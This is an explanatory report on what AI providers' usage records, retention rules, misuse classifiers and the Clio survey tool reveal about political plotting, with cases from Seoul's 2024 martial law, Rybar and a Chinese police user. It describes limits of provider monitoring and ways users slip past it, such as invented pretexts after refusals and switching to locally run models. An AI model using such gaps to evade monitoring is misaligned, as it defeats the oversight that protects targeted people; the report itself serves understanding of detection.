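# AI providers' usage records as a source of intelligence about political plotting

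## What a hosted AI service records and who can read it

A hosted AI service is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers and that people use over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. Every question a user types (a prompt) passes through the provider. The provider's usage records are everything it holds about people's use of the service: prompts, answers, files, account details, payment data, internet addresses and times.

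A hosted AI service's usage records can contain traces of political plotting, which means secret planning to seize, keep or subvert political power by unlawful means. The plotters may be outsiders or officeholders trying to stay in power. Whether anyone else sees the traces depends largely on details such as retention periods and account settings.

### From the prompt to the stored record

When an official uses ChatGPT on a phone to ask what powers a president has in a state of emergency, the phone sends its internet address, browser type and settings, and the date and time along with the question. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects the device's name and identifiers, and works out the user's general area from the internet address. The account includes the user's name, contact details and date of birth, plus payment information if the user pays.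 OpenAI also collects any files, images or recordings the user uploads. If the user connects the phone's address book, OpenAI collects it and checks which contacts use its services. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the same categories.

Courts and providers divide these records into content data, which is what the user and the model wrote, and non-content data, which covers who connected, when, from where and how they paid. A user who signs up under a false name may still be identifiable from the IP address, the device and any bank card on record.

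The provider also adds to the record the scores from its classifiers, which are automated systems that check prompts or answers for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that its abuse-monitoring logs can hold prompts, responses and classifier results.

Employers may be able to read the record too. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account can open the content of members' accounts. Even "temporary" chats, which don't appear in the user's history, remain available to eligible Enterprise customers for 30 days through an OpenAI compliance tool. If an official uses a ministry's account, people at the ministry as well as at OpenAI may be able to read the chats.

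### How long the records last

The retention periods below were in force in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its developer documentation, and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses. The programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send prompts to a model.

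| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
| Deleted consumer chat | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Business workspace chat | Until deleted, or as the customer's retention policy sets | Until deleted |
| API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Content that breaks the rules | Longer, with no fixed period | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 |
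| Consumer chats used for training | De-identified, with no fixed period | De-identified, up to 5 years |

Providers thus store an ordinary user's chats indefinitely by default. When the user deletes a chat, it disappears from their view at once and from the provider's systems within 30 days, unless the provider has a legal or security reason to keep it. A file that the user saved separately in ChatGPT remains after the chat is deleted. The exception for rule-breaking content is important here because the conversations a plotter would most want to erase are also among those a classifier is most likely to flag. Anthropic can keep the classifier's score for five years after deleting the text, and anyone who reads the score in that period can see that the conversation was flagged but can't check what it said.

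A court can also suspend deletion. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep consumer and API content that it would normally have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that obligation ended on 26 September 2025, though the company continued to store a limited set of records dating from April to September. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention.

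Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after replying. It protects users from later demands better than deletion does, because a provider cannot hand over text that it never stored. But OpenAI offers it only to approved API customers, so it does not protect people using the consumer app. The term covers only content, and some API features store data regardless. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It reserves the right to withdraw the term for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks, but promises them written notice in advance, which would alert a guilty customer.

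During 2026 providers objected to the term too, arguing that it kept them from detecting misuse. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention requirement for the company's most capable models. Anthropic argued that some misuse, including state-sponsored espionage, shows up only when classifiers can compare many requests. By November the rule applied to six models in the Fable and Mythos families, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though eligible business customers using the Fable models were temporarily exempt.

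Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the requirement hard to accept, so both companies offered a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage, scans it automatically, and sends warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system in which OpenAI employees learn the category and severity of a problem but never see the text. These arrangements suit a bank worried about a rogue employee, but if the customer's own leaders are the plotters, Anthropic's system sends the warning to them.

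### How providers find misuse

Users send millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, so detection starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files scan content and behaviour. A trained reviewer examines whatever they flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer examination, or decide that the user broke the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to block new ones. A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, and some of these end in a referral, in which the provider chooses to report the user to the police or another authority.

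This sequence fits a lone user who threatens violence better than it fits an organisation. A propaganda team may spread its work over many accounts, using each to request translations, slogans and edits that look harmless. To find such a team, investigators have to start from one account and look for others used in similar ways. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* cites an October 2025 report in which OpenAI wrote that it concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". By then the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

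Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a comparable team. Its leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources, so an investigation can begin with something that happened outside Claude. The investigators reconstruct what the actor was doing, name the people behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to improve the classifiers. In one analysis of misuse, Anthropic gave each actor a risk score that combined activity in the chat app, the coding tool and the API with classifier results and outside intelligence.

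Finally, Anthropic shares what it has learned with governments and industry partners when it judges this relevant. It also publishes threat-intelligence reports, in which a provider describes misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. These reports come late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) appeared in September and covered operations that the company had disrupted as far back as December 2025. The reports include only what the provider noticed and chose to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how much it missed.

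### Surveying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a second system for examining conversations, called Clio, to research how people use Claude (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). It summarises conversations in bulk so that employees need not open them. A model first notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as the user's task, and leaves out private details. Software converts these notes into lists of numbers and uses them to group similar conversations. Another model then writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that draw on too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check removes any summary that still contains private information. An analyst can see, for example, that many people asked for an explanation of the American political system, without seeing their chats. In a test on 19,476 artificial transcripts, Clio recovered the correct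 categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety work, Anthropic removes most of that protection. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts. Anthropic ran Clio this way on conversations about American politics and voting in the months before the 2024 US general elections. Staff found accounts to remove, but most of the election activity they removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. A provider's rules can be much stricter than the law, so a ban for political misuse is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

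Clio is also poorly suited to finding a plot, because four conspirators who share one account would not form a pattern for it to detect. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot determine what a user intends and is not useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse.

Anthropic still uses the system, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to its *Clio* (2024). The company's teams use it to study millions of conversations, and in spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies with it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that the system's privacy protections can fail, exposing personal details from individual conversations.

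### Three routes from record to intelligence

A provider that detects misuse itself can learn of a plan while it is still under way, without starting from a suspect. But this depends entirely on the classifiers and on what the provider's staff decide is worth pursuing.

A government can instead demand the records with a subpoena, court order or warrant. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires American authorities to present any one of these for non-content data, and a warrant or its equivalent for content. The request must identify the account and the period, so somebody must already suspect the user. Under these rules, legal demands are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for discovering a plot. Police who fear that records will disappear can have OpenAI preserve them for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing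 anything, unless the law forbids it or there is an exceptional reason not to, such as danger to someone.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires a judicially authorised order under Irish law before it discloses their data. Other governments generally have to go through Ireland's authorities. OpenAI may disclose data without legal process in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but a slow scheme to rig a court or postpone a vote would be unlikely to qualify. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud company as the data processor for businesses that use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, so investigators may need to approach that company instead of Anthropic.

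Investigators can also bypass the provider by seizing a device. If a phone or laptop is still signed in, they can read the owner's saved history, and the provider may never find out. The device mainly gives access to records stored elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, stores files uploaded through its Mac app in the cloud, not on the computer. Chats the owner deleted no longer appear, and OpenAI will not restore them to the account, although it may keep its own copy for up to 30 days. Seizure usually follows an arrest or a search, which for a coup tends to mean after the attempt.

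### What a conversation shows about intent

A list of web searches shows topics and times, but someone who searched for "martial law" might be plotting, frightened, or writing an essay. A conversation with an AI model tends to reveal more, because people explain their circumstances to get a better answer. They might say who a document is for, reject a draft as too blunt, or ask what would happen if parliament objected. The record also includes the model's answers, so a later reader can see what the user learned and how they used it in their next message. OpenAI points out that a message that seems harmless by itself can look different as part of a long conversation.

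The extra text can mislead, though. Users invent pretexts to get past a refusal, and Tamkin and colleagues say their method cannot close the gap between real and stated purpose. The incriminating idea may have come from the model, and several people may share the account. A single question with no context or follow-up is about as informative as a web search.

People who are not plotting can have good reasons to send the same prompts as plotters. A historian may ask how officers seized a radio station, a reporter may ask how a government could disguise payments to trolls, and a novelist may want help making a colonel's speech convincing. OpenAI acknowledges that talk of violence may be fictional, historical or political. Classifiers make mistakes even in much easier cases. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons over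 their characters' combat statistics.

An activity counts as plotting only if it involves secrecy, planning, an aim that concerns political power, and unlawful means. A covert influence operation, which uses deception to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it, counts only when it serves such a plan. "Unlawful" is best read as involving force, fraud or a breach of the constitution, since a government can make opposition a crime by decree. Exiles who secretly arrange a peaceful demonstration are dissenting, even if their home state would jail them for it. A minister who asks for help wording a decree that keeps the president in office past the constitutional limit may well be plotting, even though the prompt could read like routine legal drafting.

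## Questions about martial law put to ChatGPT in Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Troops went to the National Assembly, but its members voted the decree down within hours. Investigators later said that Lee Kwang-woo, who led the bodyguards in the Presidential Security Service, had asked ChatGPT about martial law roughly two hours before the declaration. This may be the clearest known case of someone close to a coup consulting a hosted AI service before it began.

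The English-language account is Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'*, which relies partly on the Korean daily The Hankyoreh. It lists "martial law", "declaration of martial law" and "dissolution of the National Assembly" as the subjects of the questions. Investigators say Lee, the bodyguard, asked them at about 8:30 p.m. If they are right about the time, Lee probably had some idea that martial law was coming.

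### How investigators found the queries

Lee became a suspect because of what he did in January 2025. Investigators came to arrest Yoon at his residence, and the Security Service turned them away with a cordon of 200 troops and ten buses. Around the time of the second attempt, Lee allegedly told his team to arm themselves with submachine guns. Nobody fired, and the investigators arrested Yoon.

By then the police had booked Lee for obstructing official duties, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gongjobon, Head of Security Headquarters and Head of Security Safety Headquarters*. On 3 February they tried to search the Security Service's offices for evidence against Lee and the deputy chief, Kim Seong-hoon, but withdrew after an eight-hour standoff (The Asia Business Daily, *Police Special Unit Withdraws After 8-Hour Standoff*).

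The press reported the ChatGPT queries in March. Gizmodo says they were found through digital forensics, in an investigation that also examined whether Lee had deleted records. This suggests that investigators found the queries on a device or in an account they opened from one. There is no public sign that OpenAI supplied them. The investigators were searching Lee's data because they already suspected him of something else.

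According to Jeong Tae-seon's opinion piece *How far can we allow "AI privilege"?* (2026), Korean investigators now routinely open the ChatGPT app on a suspect's phone before they look at text messages or KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. They do so because they have noticed that people ask an AI franker questions than they ask a search engine.

### What chatbot use leaves on a phone or computer

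A web browser's history records the address, title and time of each page visit. ChatGPT names each conversation after its subject, and the browser can save that name as the page title. The history may therefore show that somebody had a chat about martial law, and when, even if they later deleted the chat from their account. The browser may also hold cached fragments of the conversation and the token that keeps the user signed in.

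A phone app keeps separate files, and a backup of the phone may contain older versions of them. Users leave further traces when they take screenshots, download a file or paste an answer into a note. These files and traces show what someone did on the device, but not necessarily who that person was. That hardly matters in Lee's case, because his lawyer did not deny that Lee had asked the questions.

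Services differ in what they store and where, so examiners need a method for each. *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude in several environments and sets out a procedure for collecting the traces. A Korean study, *Comparative Analysis and Utilization of Digital Forensic Artifacts from API-based and Standalone LLMs*, compares Windows programs that send prompts to a remote server with those that run the model locally. The type of program affects where the evidence is stored, what form it takes and how long it lasts. The researchers also wrote a script that automatically extracts the traces from a copy of a disk, and in test scenarios it helped them track what a user had done.

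When a model runs locally, no provider has records of its use, but the computer can still hold evidence. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) applies forensic analysis to programs that run models locally.

### The dispute over the time

Lee's lawyer said that the forensic examination had got the time wrong and that Lee had asked his questions after the declaration. The timing matters because hardly anyone had a reason to look up martial law at 8:30. By 11 p.m. a great many South Koreans must have been doing so, and it would have been unremarkable for a bodyguard to do the same.

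One possible explanation for the dispute is that someone mistook the time a conversation began for the time of a later message in it. If Lee had opened a chat about something else at 8:30 and gone back to it at 11, that mistake would produce the investigators' version. Computers often store times in UTC, but forgetting to convert them would not explain the dispute, because it would put Korean times off by nine hours. OpenAI's logs could probably have settled the matter, but it is not publicly known whether anyone asked for them.

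Gizmodo's description of the prompts suggests the earlier time, but it is an English paraphrase of a Korean newspaper's account and too loose to rely on. Gizmodo says at one point that Lee asked what would happen if Yoon declared martial law, and somebody who had just watched Yoon do it would be unlikely to put the question that way.

Even the earlier time would not show that Lee helped plan martial law. A special counsel, an independent prosecutor appointed to investigate Yoon, concluded that he had been preparing since at least October 2023, as Yoon Min-sik (2025) reported in *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. Someone who had been involved for a year would hardly need ChatGPT to explain martial law on the last evening. Lee may have just been told, or he may have guessed. Yoon called selected ministers to a meeting before the declaration, and his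 bodyguards were well placed to notice them arriving.

### What the courts decided

On 9 July 2026 a Seoul court jailed Lee, Kim and the former head of the service, Park Jong-jun, for obstructing Yoon's arrest (Lee Ba-reum, 2026, *Former Presidential Security Service leaders jailed in court*). An appeal court has since reduced Park's sentence from four years to three (Park Min-kyung, 2026, *Park Jong-jun's sentence cut on appeal*). The offence took place in January 2025, so Lee's guilt did not depend on what he had known on 3 December, and his conviction does not settle the dispute over the queries.

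Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He appealed, and prosecutors again asked for the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to Hong Yeon-woo and Lee Yun-seok's *Yoon, facing a death penalty request, denies insurrection* (2026).

In a separate case, Yoon was convicted over drones he sent into North Korea to provoke a reaction that could justify martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court held that "benefiting the enemy" requires actual damage to South Korea's military interests, a narrower reading than the lower court's, but still found that Yoon had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law.

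Only one of Yoon's sentences is final, a seven-year term for obstructing his own arrest and related offences. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court finalizes 7-year sentence for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports that the charges included fabricating, and later destroying, a document meant to make the martial law declaration look lawful. Officials cannot destroy records on a foreign company's servers as easily as their own papers, which is one reason chat records could matter in cases against people in power.

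Courts have also convicted many of those around Yoon. The sentences below are all from first-instance trials:

- Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, received 23 years in January 2026. This was eight more than the special counsel had asked for, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years*.
- Park Sung-jae, the former justice minister, received 25 years in June, as reported in The Korea Times' *Ex-justice minister given 25-year prison sentence for martial law role* (2026).
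- Five former military commanders received between nine and 18 years in September. They had sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

### What OpenAI could have made of three questions

If Lee did ask at 8:30, OpenAI's systems held three short questions about constitutional law at that point. The third stands out because South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law but gives him no power to dissolve the National Assembly. But President Park Chung-hee did both in 1972, and a student revising for a history exam could have asked all three questions. As reported, none of the questions was a request for help with anything unlawful, so a classifier would have had little to detect. It would have been surprising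 if OpenAI had flagged the conversation or told anyone about it, and no public evidence suggests that it did.

The questions are alarming only to a reader who knows who asked them. The name on an account does not reveal a job, and other people share the name Lee Kwang-woo. Better clues would have been a government email address, a connection from the presidential office's network, an address book full of Security Service colleagues, or earlier chats about work. It is not publicly known whether Lee's account had any of these.

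Even then, the head of a president's bodyguard has professional reasons to look up emergency powers. The evidence would have been stronger if several users in the presidential office, the defence ministry and the police had all asked about martial law on an evening when nothing in the news explained it. Nobody has reported such a pattern in Seoul. To find one, a provider would have to work out which of its users were officials and then watch them as a group. Foreign intelligence services would want the resulting list of officials, and so would a president who doubted his staff's loyalty.

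Two hours would also have given a reviewer very little time to read the flagged chat, establish who Lee was, persuade colleagues that the danger was real and decide whom to tell. The Korean police would have been the obvious choice but a bad one, because Yoon had met the national and Seoul police chiefs at a safe house three hours before the announcement to discuss his plans, according to The Korea Times (2025). By the time Lee is supposed to have typed his questions, the chiefs had known about the plans for about an hour.

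Members of the National Assembly could have made better use of the information, since they had to reach the chamber and vote. But it is hard to imagine an American company calling opposition politicians to accuse their president of planning a coup, based on three questions. If Lee was only looking up a rumour, the company would have exposed a user's private chat and caused a needless political crisis.

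### Las Vegas and Delhi

Police have also learned of AI use after acts of political violence. In two such cases, the prompts were about weapons or targets, and a classifier can flag such prompts more easily than a question about the constitution.

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven people. Six days later, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). They had reviewed his ChatGPT searches and were still examining his laptop, phone and watch. The article does not specify whether the searches came from one of those devices or from OpenAI.

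Livelsberger had also left notes in which he called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country. He wrote about political grievances, but he was not trying to seize power, and the authorities said he had acted alone. He had explained his motives himself, so the chat history mainly added detail about his preparations.

The second case is the car bombing that killed 11 people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. In a 7,500-page chargesheet, which sets out the case for trial, India's National Investigation Agency accused Jasir Bilal Wani of using ChatGPT for weapons research. The agency described him as the engineer of a cell linked to an al-Qaeda offshoot. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), which misdates the bombing to 2024, drew attention to the allegation in May 2026.

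It is unclear how the agency learned of the queries. It may have found them on a device or obtained them from OpenAI. Wani also took part in a demonstration for the agency's bomb experts, so he may have told investigators about the queries himself. In that case the chargesheet would be evidence of what a suspect admitted, not of how much of his activity the provider had recorded or noticed.

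## OpenAI's 2026 reports on a Chinese police user and a Russian network

In the Seoul, Las Vegas and Delhi cases, investigators had a suspect before they learned of any prompts. OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports concern users whom the company traced itself, sometimes after a tip from another firm. The first, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (February 2024), dealt with hackers linked to governments. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) dealt with propaganda. *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) reported that operators mostly turned to OpenAI's models after obtaining email addresses and social media accounts but before publishing anything. An AI company may therefore see drafts of the posts, whereas an email provider can see the accounts and a social network can see the finished posts.

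OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (25 February 2026) includes two cases in which users did much more than draft posts. One user uploaded internal reports on Chinese police campaigns against critics, and another worked on proposals for interfering in African politics.

### A refused plan and a status report

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. OpenAI describes the user as associated with Chinese law enforcement. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and the user had a six-part plan in response. Operators would spread negative comments about her and accuse her of far-right leanings. They would email Japanese politicians, posing as foreign residents, to complain about her stance on immigration. They would also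 stir up anger over the cost of living and American tariffs, and post favourable comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. At the end of October, the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had kept five of its six parts, dropping only the one on Inner Mongolia. According to the status report, the operators had launched a set of hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators probably used Chinese models running on their own machines, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

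The two requests are better evidence together than either would be alone. An ambitious officer might draft a plan that nobody adopts, and someone might write up a campaign that other people ran, but this user knew of the campaign before it began and then reported on its progress.

OpenAI learned the second half of the story only because the account was still open. If the company had banned the user in mid-October, it would have known only of a proposal. It has not said whether staff left the account open on purpose or had not noticed it yet.

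The refused request also came about two weeks before the status report and specified the target and the methods, which made it a much better warning than three questions about martial law asked two hours before the event. OpenAI did not say in its report whether it had warned Takaichi or the Japanese government. The public learned of the campaign about four months after it started, when Takaichi had already won a landslide election.

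### What the police reports disclosed

The plan against Takaichi was a small part of the account's contents. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against foreign opponents and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. In *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, Lyngaas compared this use of ChatGPT to keeping a diary.

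One of the reports counted 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The teams ran thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and on more than 300 foreign platforms. The user mentioned over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. For example, operators would insult a dissident on X until he argued back, then file thousands of complaints about his replies so that X's automated systems would restrict his account.

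Other tactics took place offline. The user described plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures as if members of the public had made the posters. Police might also make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In the United States, operators allegedly posed as immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

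Much of the online work failed. In one update the user counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The user also estimated that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. These figures make the user's reports somewhat more believable, since a person inventing successes for a superior would have little reason to include them, though the user may have meant the 150 popular posts as a boast.

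Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argues in the company's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that likes and shares are the wrong measure. She thinks it matters more that a state has built a permanent organisation for this work, with provincial teams and hundreds of staff. She may be right, but the staffing figures come only from the user, and CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that OpenAI had evidence of just one account at the agency. The organisation's size is therefore less certain than the poor performance of its posts, which anyone can look up.

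Some of this fits the definition of political plotting even though the planners hold office. Forging documents and impersonating officials are fraud, and if the user was truthful, the police did both to protect the ruling party from its critics. The critics were mostly just posting their opinions.

### Checking the user's claims

OpenAI had a user's description of events but no access to the police force the user described, so its investigators searched social media and news archives for traces of the same events.

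| Claim by the user | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators launched a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" | A small number of posts with the hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October 2025 |
| A website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" published personal details of over 20 dissidents | A website with that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 |
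| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 Voice of America report on such rumours, and an X account calling itself his funeral committee |
| Operators got the dissident Hui Bo's X account restricted and made dozens of copies of it | A restriction on the real account, and several copies in the search results |
| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky to pre-empt them | Five accounts in Hui Bo's name, all created on 5 December 2024 |
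| Operators posed as US immigration officials | No public trace |
| Operators sent a social media company forged papers from a US county court | No public trace |

The hashtag is the best of these matches. The phrase was rare and slightly awkward in Japanese, and it appeared online around the time the user described it. Many of the accounts that posted it were created in the same few days. In November a more natural version of the phrase began to circulate with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions for the same video. The user very probably had some connection with the people posting it.

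The older matches are weaker evidence, because an outsider could have read about them. Voice of America had reported the false rumours of Jie's death in 2023, and OpenAI had itself written about the website in 2024. The public traces confirm that somebody harassed these people, but not that the user's colleagues did it.

One X account helps connect the old harassment with the new campaign. In January 2025 it posted nine replies to Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, insulting him and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. It did not post again until November, when it posted five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag. The user had separately described attacks on both Li and the group. The website is further evidence of a connection, because OpenAI had linked it to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with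 Chinese law enforcement.

OpenAI could not check the most serious claims. Only the platforms know who filed abusive complaints and how many were filed, and an officer's visit to a dissident's home may leave no public record. The user did not name the dissident whom the fake immigration officials had warned. The user was quoting a security official about the forged court papers, and the official added that the attempt had shown potential but nobody had carried it through.

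The confirmed details suggest that the user was well informed, which makes the user's other claims more plausible. A similar case from 2023 also supports them. In that case, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad and of hacking their livestreams. But the user could be accurate about a hashtag and still exaggerate what colleagues did offline. Outsiders are less able than OpenAI to judge the claims, because the company has not published the full conversations or explained how it connected the user to law enforcement.

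### Rybar's proposals for Africa

Rybar is a pro-Russian media network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to it, at least some of which were probably in Russia. The users mostly produced posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some appeared under Rybar's name, and others on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it.

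The size of the audience for these posts depended on which account posted them. In one case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while the one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

The main account's user also worked on what looked like sales documents. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients, including a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. The user then asked it to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team, apparently in Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. Another prompt concerned an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The user also asked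 about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and a sketch of options for Madagascar included inflaming protests on the ground. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI did not say which project that was.

This is probably the closest published example of a provider finding plans for political upheaval in its own records. Inflaming protests to destabilise a country differs from joining them, and a covert team that manipulates an election subverts political power by deception. The questions about Burundi and Cameroon could have come from an election observer, but they look suspicious only because the same user was editing the other documents.

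However, a sales proposal describes only what the seller hopes to sell. OpenAI named no client and reported no sign that anyone had paid. It also could not identify any activity in Africa that matched the proposals. This is only slightly reassuring, because the investigators relied on public sources, which a network of local agents would try to stay out of.

Madagascar's army took power in October 2025 after weeks of protests. OpenAI did not date the Madagascar prompt and reported nothing connecting Rybar to the protests or the takeover. The shared location is not evidence of a link, especially since the same user was pitching work in several countries.

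Providers need to be careful how they share a finding like this. A warning about foreign agents could help a government protect an election, but a government facing genuine protests could also use it to dismiss the protesters as paid agitators. A prompt about inflaming protests is not evidence of why people later attend one.

### Working outwards from a few posts

OpenAI's later reports in 2026 show more clearly how its investigators trace a handful of prompts to an organisation. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel with a website full of academic articles. Investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's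 name.

None of the articles came from ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have missed them if it had looked only at its own models' output. But the users had also asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen Telegram channels and for regular Russian-language summaries of the channels' activity. Those requests linked the institute to channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. OpenAI could not establish how the Russian users were related to a few real people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute at conferences.

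The June report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covered two groups of accounts that were probably in China. From one group's prompts and uploaded documents, OpenAI inferred that the users worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The documents explained how to build believable Facebook accounts, keep backups and avoid detection. For the other group, investigators relied on vocabulary. The users wrote like people in the public security system, and one called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, but this was not enough to identify an employer.

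OpenAI had a commercial interest in publicising this case that it did not have in most others. One group had criticised the building of data centres, which OpenAI needs, and the other had links to accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. The posts drew almost no attention, and OpenAI placed them in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation has spread. The company's commercial interest does not make the findings wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the published cases as a representative sample.

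### Why clerical work gives more away than requests for advice

The Chinese police user wanted a report edited and so had to paste it in, including staff numbers, targets and results. A request for advice, like the one from the bodyguard in Seoul, can reveal much less, because its author can keep it to one sentence, leave out names and pretend that the situation is hypothetical.

Reports to superiors are particularly useful to investigators because managers and investigators want to know much the same things, such as who did what, how much it cost and whether it worked. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an earlier Chinese group that had ChatGPT write a performance review detailing how its members had set up and run their operation. OpenAI compared the review with the group's behaviour on social media and found that they closely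 matched.

A user's report also covers work done without the provider's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users in China who were promoting a tool that searched social media for calls to attend human-rights demonstrations. The tool appeared to run on a model from Meta, so OpenAI had no records of its operation. But the users asked ChatGPT to write sales material for it, debug its code, and proofread claims that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the West.

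Translation reveals the chain of command for a similar reason. When a manager and an employee do not share a language, one of them may paste the manager's orders into ChatGPT to translate them. One user in the February 2026 report, who wrote articles for African news sites, sometimes entered instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager. In a campaign about a Russian "cult leader" arrested in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked for help carrying out instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates.

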